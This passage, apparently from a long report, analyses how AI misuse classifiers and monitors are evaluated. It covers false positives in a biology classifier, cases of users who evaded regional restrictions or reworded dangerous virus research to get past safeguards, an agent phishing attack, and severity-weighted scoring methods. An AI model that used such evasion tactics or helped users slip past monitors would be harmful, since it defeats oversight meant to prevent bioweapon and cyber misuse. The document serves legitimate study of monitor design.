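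It is doubtful that those extra flags prevented much harm. According to Anthropic, the jailbreak hadn't exposed any capability unique to its most powerful models. Two months later, the company decided to let everyone use the next version, Fable 5.1, to find vulnerabilities, though not to develop exploits. Much of what Amazon's researchers had got the model to do was then no longer a violation. The July classifier did help get the model back to its users, since US government testers called the new safeguards "extraordinarily strong" and the export controls ended.

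On August 7, Anthropic replaced the biology classifier. The company had spent several weeks rewriting the classifier's constitution, the rules that separate allowed from blocked content, to describe exemptions for harmless uses in detail. It consulted internal and external experts, wrote new training data from the revised rules and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's tests, biology fallbacks fell by about 85%. People could now ask Fable 5 about lab results, symptoms and textbook biology. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, by then Claude Opus 5.

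These results suggest that at least 85% of the launch classifier's biology flags were false positives, which would put its precision at 15% or less. This assumes that the mix of questions stayed the same and that the new classifier released only questions that Anthropic had never considered dangerous.

The September release reduced interventions in cybersecurity, where users of the coding tool Claude Code could expect about 60% fewer per session. It brought no further cut in biology. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* repeats the 85% figure, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the new version confirms that the biology safeguards are unchanged from Fable 5.

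Anthropic also describes this as 60% fewer false positives, but the two measures differ. Some of the fall came because Anthropic decided to allow searches for vulnerabilities, which changed the rules rather than the classifier's accuracy. The system card says that Anthropic widened the safety margin for cybersecurity because Fable 5.1 is better at hacking, and that Fable 5.1's safeguards still trigger more often than Opus 5's.

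These reductions don't measure how many dangerous requests the classifiers miss. Suppose the launch classifier blocked 100,000 biology questions, 50 of them dangerous, and the new one blocks 15,000. Blocks would fall by 85% whether the 15,000 included all 50 dangerous questions or none. Anthropic verified that the new classifier would "still generally trigger" for harmful and dual-use research content, but published no miss rate in either the August announcement or its September launch post. To estimate one, Anthropic would have to grade a sample of the questions that only the old classifier blocked.

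### The argument for a wide safety margin

Anthropic sorts biology questions into four groups: clearly harmful, dual-use, very likely harmless and clearly harmless. It blocks the first two. It also blocks questions that are very likely harmless as a safety margin, in case the classifier is wrong about some of them.

The argument for a margin begins with how hard dangerous biology is to recognise. Scientists who make live vaccines have to grow the pathogen they want to protect against, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came from research on toxins in snake venom. American intelligence agencies believe that several states maintain offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes. A researcher in such a programme would know how to make a dangerous task look like ordinary science.

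Fable 5 can outperform experts on some complex biological tasks, and Anthropic's tests indicated that it could give a malicious user capabilities unavailable anywhere else. Anthropic's older classifiers had covered only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons, and the company was no longer certain that this was enough.

The company could have held the model back until it had a better classifier, but it estimates that this would have delayed general access by weeks or months. Compared with that delay, the broad block left biologists little worse off, because they would have been using an Opus model in June either way. Programmers, lawyers and everyone else got Fable 5 about two months before the biology classifier was ready, although the model was suspended for some of those weeks.

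The scale of a possible catastrophe also strengthens the argument. Suppose the margin blocks 10 million harmless questions, at an average cost to the user of $1. If it has a one-in-100,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe that would do $1 trillion of damage, the expected benefit equals the cost. A small chance of stopping an engineered pandemic could therefore outweigh the cost of blocking many harmless questions.

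This calculation is only as reliable as its estimate of the probability that the margin stops a catastrophe a narrower classifier would have allowed. If dangerous requests never fall within the margin, that probability is zero, and the margin has no benefit however large the catastrophe would be. Without evidence about the probability, the same reasoning would justify blocking all questions about chemistry or medicine, or every question from anyone who has ever asked about a virus.

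The argument for releasing early with a crude classifier also holds only until a better one is ready. Anthropic seems to accept this, since it replaced the classifier within two months and describes the remaining false positives as something to reduce.

### What a blocked harmless question costs

A fallback does little harm when the question is simple. Anthropic reports that on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of difficult questions from many academic fields, Fable 5 scored 57.8% without tools and Opus 5 scored 56.6%. A student who asks how cells divide will probably get an equally good answer from either model.

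An interruption does more harm when the model is in the middle of a long task. If an agent has worked for three hours on a hospital's database and then stops at a column of virus names, the user may lose the whole afternoon's work. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of how well models operate a computer, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 scored zero on every task where a safeguard intervened. False positives therefore need severity grades as much as violations do, because an operator who only counts them will treat the student's question and the lost afternoon of work as equal.

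Extra flags harm researchers most, and the false-positive rate leaves out most of that harm. A scientist who asks Fable 5 to help design a vaccine against a dangerous virus is asking a dual-use question, which the classifier is supposed to block. The flag is correct under Anthropic's rules, so it isn't a false positive, even though the work is valuable and legitimate. Anthropic thinks AI's greatest opportunity to do good is in biology and medicine, but it acknowledges that Fable 5 isn't yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

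This is close to overdiagnosis in medicine, and a more accurate classifier can't solve the problem, because a legitimate question and a dangerous one may be worded identically. Anthropic checks the person asking instead. Its Life Sciences Verification Program gives vetted scientists access to Mythos 5.1, though in September it had enrolled only its first participants, and the model was available only to certain American organisations.

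Some users respond to blocks by leaving. Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests to different AI models, told Axios in *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of its interventions. If they move to a model with weaker safeguards, the operator loses customers and can no longer monitor any who are dangerous.

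### Whether the margin catches serious cases

The best public evidence comes from Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which describes five investigations of biological research that could support weapons development, all involving people who had got around Anthropic's regional restrictions. Anthropic's classifiers stopped only one of the five outright.

| Research | What the classifiers did | What the user got |
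|---|---|---|
| Making chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity | Blocked every exchange about the grant application | Nothing at first; editorial help later |
| Adapting bird flu to mammals | Blocked the work on stronger models | Mostly clerical help from Claude's weakest models |
| How smallpox's relatives evade immunity | Did not block it | A complete grant application from Opus 5 in about an hour |
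| An atlas of venom toxins, with software to optimise them | Largely allowed it | Help building both |
| Redesigning toxins for a national programme | Largely allowed it | Research help and progress reports |

The classifiers worked well on the subjects they were built for. In the bird flu case, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude, but the classifiers limited the researcher to models that couldn't do expert-level biology. Anthropic says the classifiers let the toxin work through by design, because they were meant to keep novices from making known weapons.

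None of the five cases involved Fable 5, so they can't test its margin directly. Most would probably trigger its classifier, which covers virology, toxicology and molecular design, but Anthropic still blocks these dual-use subjects after the August rewrite. None resembles the questions about symptoms and lab results that the rewrite stopped blocking. The cases therefore support blocking a wide range of advanced research, but give little reason to block elementary biology.

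The chikungunya case offers some support for a margin around advanced research. After Anthropic banned the accounts, the people involved returned within days. Claude then helped edit research materials that described the changes to the virus mainly as a loss of function rather than a gain. If the new wording helped the work get past the classifier, a wider margin might have stopped it.

Blocked users can also still get help from a fallback model. When Fable 5 blocks a question about smallpox's relatives, it passes the question to Opus 5, which wrote the grant application in the third case. Opus 5 has its own classifiers, but they allowed the application because its stated aim was to weaken the virus. Fable 5's block therefore prevents only the extra help that Fable 5 could give beyond Opus 5. That difference may matter a great deal for a serious attacker, but Anthropic has to show that it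 does before it can credit the block with preventing a catastrophe.

It isn't certain that these five cases were serious. Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, told Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, that all the pathogens are current threats to public health, so studying them is not suspicious in itself. Military institutes also research diseases to protect their own troops. Koblentz said that hiding from Anthropic could be a sign of a weapons programme, or could just mean that scientists wanted the best tools. Tom Inglesby, who directs the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, credited Anthropic with catching the attempts and publishing them.

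Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions of hostile states and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Even among users Anthropic had good reason to watch, dangerous work was uncommon or hard to identify.

### Suspension, police and loss of privacy

Some flags have much worse consequences for people than a weaker answer. Anthropic banned the accounts in the five biology cases, although it does not claim that the scientists meant any harm. It withheld their names because identifying them could put them in danger. All of the users had also broken the rule against access from unsupported countries, which gave the bans a firmer basis than the biology alone.

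A ban can affect much more than the conversation that caused it. When Anthropic investigated a group of freelancers in Russia who were building software for attack drones, it linked nine accounts to them, eight of which had been used only for ordinary freelance work. In such cases, Anthropic bans every account it can link to the people involved. That makes sense when the same people are behind all the accounts, but if a link were mistaken, an innocent customer would lose their account. Criminals also use API keys stolen from legitimate companies, so an automatic suspension could cut off the victim of the theft.

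Published counts of bans don't show how many were wrongful. Anthropic analysed 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, choosing those with enough detail to study the attackers' techniques. That selection would have left out cases with thin evidence, where a wrongful ban is most likely. An operator could estimate the error rate by having a second reviewer examine a random sample of bans, including those that nobody appealed.

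Police referral is rarer and more serious. In *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), OpenAI said it sends conversations in which users plan to harm others to a small team of reviewers. The team can ban accounts and may contact the police if it finds an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others. At the time, OpenAI did not refer self-harm cases to the police, to respect users' privacy.

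Human review makes wrongful referrals less likely, but they still increase as more harmless conversations are flagged. Suppose reviewers mistakenly refer one harmless conversation in every 1,000 they read. A service with 100 million conversations a day would report about 10 innocent people a day at the strict threshold in the earlier example, and about 500 at the loose one.

Kashmir Hill's 2022 New York Times article, *A Dad Took Photos of His Naked Toddler for the Doctor. Google Flagged Him as a Criminal*, describes how a mistaken flag harmed one user. A father in San Francisco had photographed his son's infected groin because a nurse asked for pictures. Google's software flagged the photos as abuse, and the company closed his account and reported him. He lost his email, contacts, phone number and years of photographs. The police investigated and found he had committed no crime, but Google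 still refused to restore the account.

Users can lose privacy even if they are never flagged. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it began keeping all traffic on its most powerful models for 30 days, including traffic from business customers. It promised to log every time a person looked at the data, to delete the data after 30 days in almost all cases, and not to train models on it. The company expected the data to help it detect attacks spread over many requests and reduce false positives. Some testers withheld their test questions from Fable 5 because of the policy, according to *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems*.

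The chikungunya case shows why Anthropic wanted the data. The platform involved had used a service that retained no data, which hid what its customers were asking. But many businesses have good reasons to keep their data private, and Anthropic is now introducing a system in which large customers store the data in their own cloud and, by default, carry out any human review themselves. Until that system is ready, eligible customers can use Fable 5.1 with no data retention. The new system gives customers more privacy from Anthropic, but employers may now review their employees' conversations.

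Investigations can also expose the data of people who never chose to use the service. Anthropic found that the Chinese developers Moonshot and DeepSeek had secretly forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude. Conversations that Chinese developers fed to Claude, in at least a dozen languages, contained names, email addresses and company data from hundreds of people.

The developer sets the threshold for flags, but extra flags mostly burden biologists, security researchers and people whose innocent behaviour looks suspicious. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told the Associated Press that companies like Anthropic and OpenAI are making "value judgments at societal scale" without democratic oversight, in a story WDBO carried as *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI that could have supported biological weapons*.

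## Building a severity-weighted score

F1, one of the commonest scores for classifiers, combines precision and recall in a single number:

F1 = 2 × violations flagged ÷ (all flags + all violations).

In the example of a million conversations, loosening the threshold raises the number of flags from 514 to 6,408, but F1 only rises from 0.33 to 0.34. Starting from the strict threshold, F1 improves if the extra flags contain at least one violation for every 5.1 false positives. Loosening the threshold adds one for every 4.9, so F1 barely changes. F1 also counts every violation equally, whether it is a rude poem or working ransomware.

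The retrained monitor described earlier catches 1,700 minor violations but only 10 serious ones, yet it does even better by this measure. Its F1 is 0.39 if it has as many false positives as the loose threshold.

Accuracy is the share of conversations that the monitor classifies correctly. It is 99.83% at the strict threshold and 99.44% at the loose one. A monitor that never flagged anything would score 99.80%, more than this monitor does at the loose threshold. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, show that using accuracy amounts to assuming that a miss and a false positive are equally bad. Accuracy was still the most common measure at two of the three 2024 conferences whose papers they reviewed.

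F1 also depends on how testers count cases. *Shortcut Sensitivity in Agent-Safety Evaluations* (2026) reports that the monitor TS-Guard had an F1 of 0.90 when each agent step counted equally and 0.72 when each interaction did. Harmful interactions in the test had about seven steps and harmless ones fewer than two, so counting by step made harm look more common. Pramod and colleagues avoid F1 for a similar reason, since misuse is rare in real traffic but common in a test designed to study it.

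### Recall at each level of severity

The simplest remedy is to report severity-specific recall. If *n*ₛ is the number of violations at level *s*, and *c*ₛ is the number of those that the monitor flags, then

recall at level *s* = *c*ₛ ÷ *n*ₛ.

| | Strict threshold | Loose threshold | Retrained monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall for serious violations | 70% | 90% | 50% |
| Recall for minor violations | 20% | 70% | 85% |
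| Overall recall | 20% | 70% | 85% |
| Flags | 514 | 6,408 | 6,700 |
| F1 | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.39 |

Overall recall is almost identical to recall for minor violations because 99% of violations are minor.

Some researchers would report a table like this without combining it into a single score. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) deliberately avoid a single score in *FUSE*, which measures how dangerous language models are. They report how often a model withholds harmful content separately from how severe its answers are when it complies. Among 12 commercial models, those that resisted attacks best did not give less dangerous answers once they complied, which a combined score could have hidden.

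An operator should keep the table for the same reason. But it still has to choose one threshold, and that choice implies how many extra flags it will accept to catch a serious problem.

### Recall with a fixed number of reviews

Recall at a review budget, described earlier, can count serious cases alone. If reviewers can read *K* flags, then

serious recall at *K* = serious cases among the first *K* flags reviewed ÷ all serious cases.

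With 1,000 reviews in random order, this is 70% at the strict threshold and 14% at the loose one. In score order, it is 70% at the strict threshold and about 72% at the loose one.

Flores and colleagues show that when *K* is fixed, recall at *K* ranks classifiers in the same order as a full cost-benefit calculation. Every classifier uses the same number of reviews, so the cost of reviewing cancels out. Their result covers a single kind of target. With several levels of severity, the operator would compare classifiers by the severity-weighted total of the cases that reviewers reach.

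An operator can't use recall at *K* to decide whether to pay for more reviews. It also leaves out the harm to users when a flag blocks them before anyone reviews the flag.

### Weighted recall

Weighted recall gives each violation a weight for its severity, *w*ₛ, and measures the share of the total weight that the monitor catches. With Σ meaning the sum over all levels of severity,

weighted recall = Σ(*w*ₛ × *c*ₛ) ÷ Σ(*w*ₛ × *n*ₛ).

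If a serious violation has a weight of 1,000 and a minor one a weight of 1, the retrained monitor now comes last, with a weighted recall of 53%, compared with 65% at the strict threshold and 88% at the loose one.

Small differences in weight have almost no effect when serious cases are rare. *Auditing Agent Harness Safety* (2026), which scores the behaviour of AI agents, subtracts 0.15 for each low-severity violation and 0.30 for each high-severity one. With the same two-to-one ratio, weighted recall in the example would be 21% at the strict threshold and 70% at the loose one. These figures are almost the same as with no weights, because the 2,000 minor violations would still carry 98% of the total weight.

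Weighted recall also ignores false positives, so a monitor that flagged every conversation would score 100%. A weighted F1 can account for them. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht et al., 2025) uses one to score medical advice from AI systems, with larger weights for errors that could cause more harm. The measure penalises both harmful recommendations and the omission of necessary ones. Counting omissions matters because they accounted for more than 80% of the severe errors.

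The weighted F1 formula still determines how much each false positive lowers the score, and that amount changes with the monitor's performance. In the example, with a weight of 1,000 for serious violations and 1 for each false positive, the loose threshold scores higher, 0.84 to 0.79. An operator that wants to set the penalty for false positives itself needs a different formula.

### Net benefit in medicine

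Doctors face the same choice when they decide which patients to treat or test further. *Decision curve analysis* (Vickers and Elkin, 2006) proposed a way to compare diagnostic methods by their consequences, using only patients' test results, their diagnoses and a judgment about how bad one kind of error is relative to the other.

Rousson and Zumbrunn (2011), in *Decision curve analysis revisited*, set out the derivation. Suppose a patient has a disease with probability *p*. Treating someone who has the disease brings a profit *P*, and treating someone who doesn't causes a loss *L*. The doctor should treat the patient if the expected profit is larger than the expected loss:

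*p* × *P* > (1 − *p*) × *L*.

At some threshold probability *t*, the two sides are equal and the doctor has no preference. Rearranging gives

*t* ÷ (1 − *t*) = *L* ÷ *P*.

The threshold therefore shows how the doctor weighs the two errors. In *Extensions to decision curve analysis* (Vickers, Cronin and colleagues, 2008), a man who would have a biopsy only if his risk of cancer were at least 20% considers a missed cancer four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. *Uncertainty and the Value of Information in Risk Prediction Modeling* uses a 2% threshold for aggressive treatment after a heart attack as an example, which implies that the benefit of treating correctly is 49 times the harm of treating unnecessarily.

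Now suppose that a test leads doctors to treat *TP* patients who have the disease and *FP* who don't, out of *N* patients in all. The total benefit is *TP* × *P* − *FP* × *L*. Dividing by *N* and by *P* gives the net benefit per patient, measured in correctly treated patients:

net benefit = *TP* ÷ *N* − (*FP* ÷ *N*) × *t* ÷ (1 − *t*).

The doctor never has to put a value on *P* or *L* separately, because only their ratio appears.

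Vickers, Van Calster and Steyerberg (2016), in *Net benefit approaches to the evaluation of prediction models*, illustrate this with 100 men who might need a prostate biopsy. Biopsying all of them would find 25 dangerous cancers and be unnecessary for 75 men. Using a new blood marker to choose whom to biopsy would reduce the unnecessary biopsies to 50 but miss three of the cancers. A urologist willing to do at most ten biopsies to find one dangerous cancer accepts nine unnecessary biopsies per cancer, so each unnecessary biopsy subtracts a ninth of a cancer from the net benefit. Biopsying everyone then has a net benefit of 25 − 75 ÷ 9 = 16.7 cancers per 100 men, and using the marker has 22 − 50 ÷ 9 = 16.4, so this urologist does better without the marker. For a urologist willing to do at most five biopsies per dangerous cancer, a threshold of 20%, the figures are 6.25 and 9.5, and using the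 marker is clearly better.

*A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) classes low-grade prostate cancer as overdiagnosis, so only dangerous cancers count as catches. A biopsy that finds a low-grade cancer is therefore as unnecessary as one that finds nothing.

### Net benefit for a monitor

A monitor needs two changes to the formula. It has several levels of severity, and somebody has to handle every flag, including the correct ones. Let *w*ₛ now be the value of catching a violation at level *s*. Let *F* be the number of flags and *k* the cost of handling each one. Let *H* be the number of harmless conversations flagged, and *h* the additional cost to each user affected. Then

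net benefit = Σ(*w*ₛ × *c*ₛ) − *k* × *F* − *h* × *H*.

Suppose that each flag costs one unit, a minor catch is worth one unit, a serious catch is worth 1,000, and there is no additional cost to harmless users. The net benefits per million conversations are

- strict threshold: 14 × 1,000 + 400 − 514 = 13,886
- loose threshold: 18 × 1,000 + 1,400 − 6,408 = 12,992.

The strict threshold wins by 894 units. If a unit is five minutes of a reviewer's time, that is about 75 hours.

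The result depends on the value of a serious catch, which nobody knows exactly. It is easier to calculate the value at which the two thresholds are equally good. Loosening the threshold adds 5,894 units of cost, 1,000 units of minor catches and four serious catches. It breaks even when the serious catches cover the remaining cost:

break-even value = (5,894 − 1,000) ÷ 4 ≈ 1,224.

The loose threshold is better if a serious catch is worth more than about 102 hours of reviewing. Other assumptions give very different answers.

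| Assumptions | Break-even value of a serious catch |
|---|---|
| Each flag costs 1 and each minor catch is worth 1 | 1,224 |
| Each flag costs only half a unit | 487 |
| Minor catches are worth nothing | 1,474 |
| Flagging a harmless conversation costs 2 in total | 2,446 |
| Flagging a harmless conversation costs 10 in total | 12,226 |

The burden on harmless users matters most here because they receive nearly all the extra flags. A flag that only sends a conversation to a reviewer has little effect on the user. Ten units, or 50 minutes of someone's time, seems a modest weight for a flag that stops an agent halfway through a long task. It could therefore be reasonable to give the same monitor a loose threshold for review and a strict one for blocking.

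The value assigned to minor catches also needs care. If the penalty is less than 0.17 units per flag, the minor catches alone would outweigh the penalty for the looser threshold's extra flags, even if it caught no additional serious cases. An operator that gives minor catches a generous value can therefore make overdiagnosis look worthwhile. Overdiagnosed violations should add nothing to the score.

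A serious catch is also worth only as much as the harm the response can prevent. Suppose a serious case would cause 2,000 units of harm. If banning the user prevents half of it on average, the catch is worth 1,000 units, and the strict threshold is better. If faster bans prevented 80%, the catch would be worth 1,600 units, and the loose threshold would be better.

To compare two different monitors, the operator should also subtract the cost of running each one. In a 2016 paper, Vickers and colleagues make a similar adjustment for tests that are expensive or invasive. If a doctor would order at most 30 perfectly accurate scans to find one cancer, the doctor subtracts a thirtieth of a cancer for each patient scanned. Running costs cancel out when the operator is only choosing between thresholds for one monitor.

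### A range of weights

An operator can plot the net benefit of each option over a range of values for a serious catch, without having to settle on one. Decision curve analysis does the same over a range of thresholds, and its options include treating everyone and treating no one.

| Value of a serious catch | Best option in the example |
|---|---|
| Less than 8 | Flag nothing |
| 8 to 1,224 | Strict threshold |
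| 1,224 to about 496,000 | Loose threshold |
| More than about 496,000 | Flag every conversation |

The 2016 paper suggests choosing a reasonable range by asking how many tests a doctor would do to find one case. A urologist in the paper rules out biopsies below a 5% risk of dangerous cancer, partly because about 4% of biopsies cause an infection, but can't imagine many patients refusing a biopsy at a risk above 20%. An operator could similarly ask its safety team how many extra flags they would certainly read to find one additional serious case, and how many would be too many. If the answers were 200 and 1,000, the strict threshold would be better throughout the range, and the team wouldn't need to argue about the exact value.

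If the range included the break-even value, the operator could average net benefit over the range. Flores and colleagues propose scores that average only over plausible costs, because standard scores include costs that no one would accept. In the example, net benefit rises in a straight line with the value of a serious catch, so its average over a range is the net benefit at the average value. If every value from 500 to 2,000 seems equally likely, the average is 1,250, and the loose threshold's net benefit is only slightly higher, by 106 units out of more than 17,000.

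The team should judge the extra flags separately from the original ones. In the kidney data that Llewelyn reanalysed, doctors would have to treat about 11 patients excreting 80 micrograms of protein a minute to prevent one case of kidney disease, but about 35 patients excreting 20 micrograms. A doctor might reasonably treat the first group but not the second.

It is safer to estimate the catches and flags at several thresholds from graded samples, and choose the threshold with the highest net benefit, than to calculate the threshold directly from the weights. If minor catches are worth nothing and a serious catch is worth 1,000 units, the direct calculation justifies flagging any conversation with more than a 0.1% chance of being serious. But this works only if the monitor's scores are accurate probabilities, and a suspicion score of 7 out of 10 isn't a probability. The 2019 guide by Vickers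 and colleagues gives the example of a cancer model whose predictions are all ten times too low. It would still rank patients well, but a man with a 40% risk would hear that his risk was 4% and decline a biopsy.

### Weights and floors

Some operators may not want to put a price on a serious case at all. They can set a floor instead, which means choosing a minimum recall for serious violations and then the threshold that meets it with the fewest flags. In symbols, for a required recall *r*,

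minimise *F*, subject to serious catches ÷ all serious violations ≥ *r*.

Between the two thresholds in the example, a floor of 70% selects the strict one and a floor of 85% selects the loose one.

A floor is easy to explain and audit. A monitor that misses it can't make up for that with any number of minor catches, whereas a weighted score with badly chosen weights can reward a monitor for finding thousands of rude poems. With a floor, the operator also doesn't have to argue about whether a ransomware attack is worth 1,000 units or 5,000.

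However, a floor can add a very large number of flags without anyone noticing. Suppose the operator raises it from 90% to 95%, so the monitor must catch 19 of the 20 serious cases instead of 18. If the last two cases score no higher than ordinary harmless conversations, the monitor would have to flag about 330,000 more conversations, on average, to find one of them. Net benefit would fall unless a serious case were worth hundreds of thousands of units.

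Recall floors also create an arbitrary cutoff. With a floor of 85%, a monitor with 84% recall and 600 flags fails, while one with 86% recall and 60,000 flags passes. If there are only 20 serious cases, each one moves measured recall by five percentage points, so a monitor could pass or fail by chance.

The two methods work well together. An operator can use a floor to exclude monitors that miss too many of the worst cases, then use net benefit to choose among the rest. *MedConsultBench* (2026), a test of AI systems that conduct medical consultations, takes a similar approach. It combines many measures in a weighted score but caps the total if a system recommends a treatment with a hard safety violation, such as a drug the patient must never take.

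### Catastrophic cases

A catastrophe can have a large enough weight to dominate the score, even if it is very rare. Suppose that one conversation in 100 million could lead to a catastrophe, and catching it is worth 10 million units. A million conversations then contain, on average, 0.01 catastrophes, worth 100,000 units, while all 20 serious cases together are worth only 20,000.

A one-percentage-point difference in recall for catastrophic cases would be worth 1,000 units, more than the 894 that separate the two thresholds. The choice would then depend on how well each threshold catches a kind of case the operator has probably never seen. Nobody could measure a one-point difference in that recall from live traffic.

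Capping the score doesn't solve this problem. *A Comparative Analysis of Ethical and Safety Gaps in LLMs* (Tereshchenko and Hämäläinen, 2025) rates how dangerous a model's answers are by adding weighted counts of unsafe answers, with extra penalties for critical ones, and caps the total at 100. Two models that reach 100 look equally dangerous, even if one gave slightly worse advice about drugs and the other gave instructions for a chemical weapon.

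A large weight can also have no effect because no incident receives it. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) gave minor incidents a weight of 3 and severe ones a weight of 50, but none of the incidents were severe, and 96% were negligible or minor. The study therefore concluded that the weighted series had limited power to distinguish between trends. A month of real traffic will usually contain no catastrophes, so an operator that relies on it will have the same problem.

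Catastrophic cases are better handled outside the weighted sum, with their own minimum recall measured on planted test cases. That minimum should allow for some misses. If one miss meant failure, a monitor with 99% recall would fail 10% of the time with ten test cases and 63% of the time with a hundred, so the operator would have a reason to test less.

### Flags that come too late

All the formulas so far give full credit for any flag on a serious case, even one raised after the harm is done. Pramod and colleagues describe an attack in which an agent commits to sending a phishing email in its 25th message, collects the victims' passwords, and sends the stolen data to the attacker in the 68th. A flag on message 25 could prevent the theft, while one on message 71 could only help with the investigation.

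They therefore divide recall into three parts:

recall = share flagged too early + share flagged in time + share flagged too late.

A flag is in time if it falls within the stretch of messages marked in each attack, typically ten for split attacks and two for prompt injections. A human reviewer has little chance of intervening within two messages, so a flag for prompt injection has to pause the agent automatically.

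Their strict measure gives no credit for a late flag, although one might still let the operator ban the user or warn the victims. It also gives the same credit for stopping the phishing email as for intervening after the agent has collected the passwords. For a severity-weighted score, the operator can instead multiply the value of each catch by the share of the harm that the flag could still prevent. An early flag should count if it leads a reviewer to recognise and stop the attack.

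Timeliness can reverse a comparison between thresholds. Suppose reviewers read all 14 serious flags from the strict threshold in time. The loose threshold produces a longer queue, so they reach five of its 18 serious flags late, when each is worth a fifth of its full value. The loose threshold then has the equivalent of 13 + 5 × 0.2 = 14 timely catches, the same as the strict one. If minor catches and flags are valued as before, the loose threshold cannot score higher, however much a serious catch is worth.

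### When severity weights make little difference

Weighting adds little if a system's errors are spread evenly across levels of severity. He (2026), in *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge Bases*, tested this on a system that answers questions about British building regulations. Each of the 150 questions had a weight of 3 if it concerned life safety, 2 if it concerned compliance and 1 otherwise. Let *w*ᵢ be the weight of question *i*, and let *e*ᵢ be 1 if the system answered it wrongly and 0 if it answered correctly. The severity tilt is the difference between the weighted and unweighted error rates:

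tilt = Σ(*w*ᵢ × *e*ᵢ) ÷ Σ*w*ᵢ − Σ*e*ᵢ ÷ number of questions answered.

A positive tilt means errors are concentrated in the more serious questions. The average tilt over 97 runs was +0.005, or half a percentage point. Of the 95 runs with an uncertainty range, 87 had a range that included zero.

These weights could make little difference. They could raise the error rate by at most 17%, and they actually changed it by about 4%. The largest increase would occur if every error fell on a question with the maximum weight. The weighted error rate would then be the unweighted rate multiplied by the maximum weight over the average weight, or 3 ÷ 2.57 = 1.17. The weights were also unreliable, since a blind second rating agreed with the first on only 91 of the 150 questions.

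An operator can calculate the same tilt for a monitor from the violations it misses. With a weight of 1,000 for serious cases, the tilt is −0.45 at the strict threshold and −0.18 at the loose one. Both values are negative because the monitor misses a smaller share of serious cases than of minor ones. The retrained monitor's tilt is +0.31, a clear warning that it misses a larger share of serious cases than of minor ones.

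A small tilt is reassuring only if the weights are far enough apart to reveal a problem. With a weight of 3 for serious violations and 1 for minor ones, the retrained monitor's tilt would be +0.007, even though it misses half of the serious cases.

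## Checking that the score measures what matters

A severity-weighted score depends on the grades people assign, a small number of serious cases and a judgment about weights. If any of these is unreliable, the score can look precise but measure harm poorly. The grades are the first thing to check because every other check relies on them.

### Whether graders agree

Suppose two people independently grade the same 100 flags.

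| | Second grader: harmless | Second grader: minor | Second grader: serious |
|---|---|---|---|
| First grader: harmless | 42 | 8 | 0 |
| First grader: minor | 8 | 28 | 4 |
| First grader: serious | 0 | 4 | 6 |

They agree on 76 flags, but some of those matches are luck. Each grader calls 50 flags harmless, 40 minor and 10 serious. If they handed out grades at random in those proportions, they would still match 0.5² + 0.4² + 0.1² = 42% of the time. Cohen's kappa (κ) measures how far they get from chance towards perfect agreement:

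κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement) = (0.76 − 0.42) ÷ 0.58 = 0.59.

Weighted kappa gives partial credit for near misses. On a three-grade scale, linear weights count neighbouring grades as half a match. Observed agreement rises to 0.88 and chance agreement to 0.66, so kappa is 0.65. Quadratic weights count neighbouring grades as three quarters of a match, which raises kappa to 0.73.

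The graders agree on only 6 of the 14 flags that either called serious, although their weighted kappa of 0.73 is substantial agreement by the usual conventions. If a serious catch is worth 1,000 minor ones, the line between minor and serious matters most, and weighted kappa counts a disagreement there as a small one. Kappa for serious versus not serious is 0.56.

Settling disagreements by taking the higher grade then gives 14 serious cases, while taking the lower one gives 6. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) used the higher grade when severity grades were split, and *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) used the lower.

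Experts can disagree about severity far more than this. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists graded 360 AI answers to invented mental health questions after a 90-minute session to align their use of the scale. Their grades for severity of potential harm had an intraclass correlation of 0.19, meaning that roughly 19% of the variation in grades came from differences between the answers. Researchers usually want at least 0.40. Krippendorff's alpha, another measure of agreement, was −0.001, which is no better than chance.

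The psychiatrists disagreed most about answers on psychosis and suicide, and least about those on ADHD. Interviews suggested that they had different standards. One looked first for direct harm, another asked whether the answer would lead the person to seek help, and the third put most weight on cultural context. More training might not resolve these differences, and averaging the three grades produces a score that doesn't reflect any one psychiatrist's standard.

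The low figure may come partly from a lack of variety in the answers. One psychiatrist's severity ratings averaged 4.73 on a five-point scale, and when nearly every answer gets the same grade, graders have little variation to agree on. But agreement was also low in radiology. In *Retrieval-augmented reasoning reshapes collective reliability in text-based radiology question answering*, two radiologists and a trainee graded how much harm wrong answers could do, and kappa was 0.18.

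More concrete scales seem to help raters agree. *Beyond the Flag* (Krishnan, Ahn and Kim, 2026) reports quadratic-weighted kappas of 0.94 to 0.96 between psychiatrists who graded posts from a suicide forum. The scale's four levels depend largely on facts in the text, such as whether the writer mentions a method or has written a note. The psychiatrists graded only 20 posts in common and all worked in the same department, so the figures are imprecise and probably too high.

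Even with a kappa that high, one of the grades can be unreliable. In *Epistemic Policy Divergence in Multi-Turn LLM Contamination* (2026), a human reviewer checked the severity grades an AI judge had given on a five-point scale. The quadratic-weighted kappa was 0.97, but the reviewer rejected 15 of the 19 cases the judge had graded 4. Agreement was nearly perfect at both ends of the scale, where most of the cases were.

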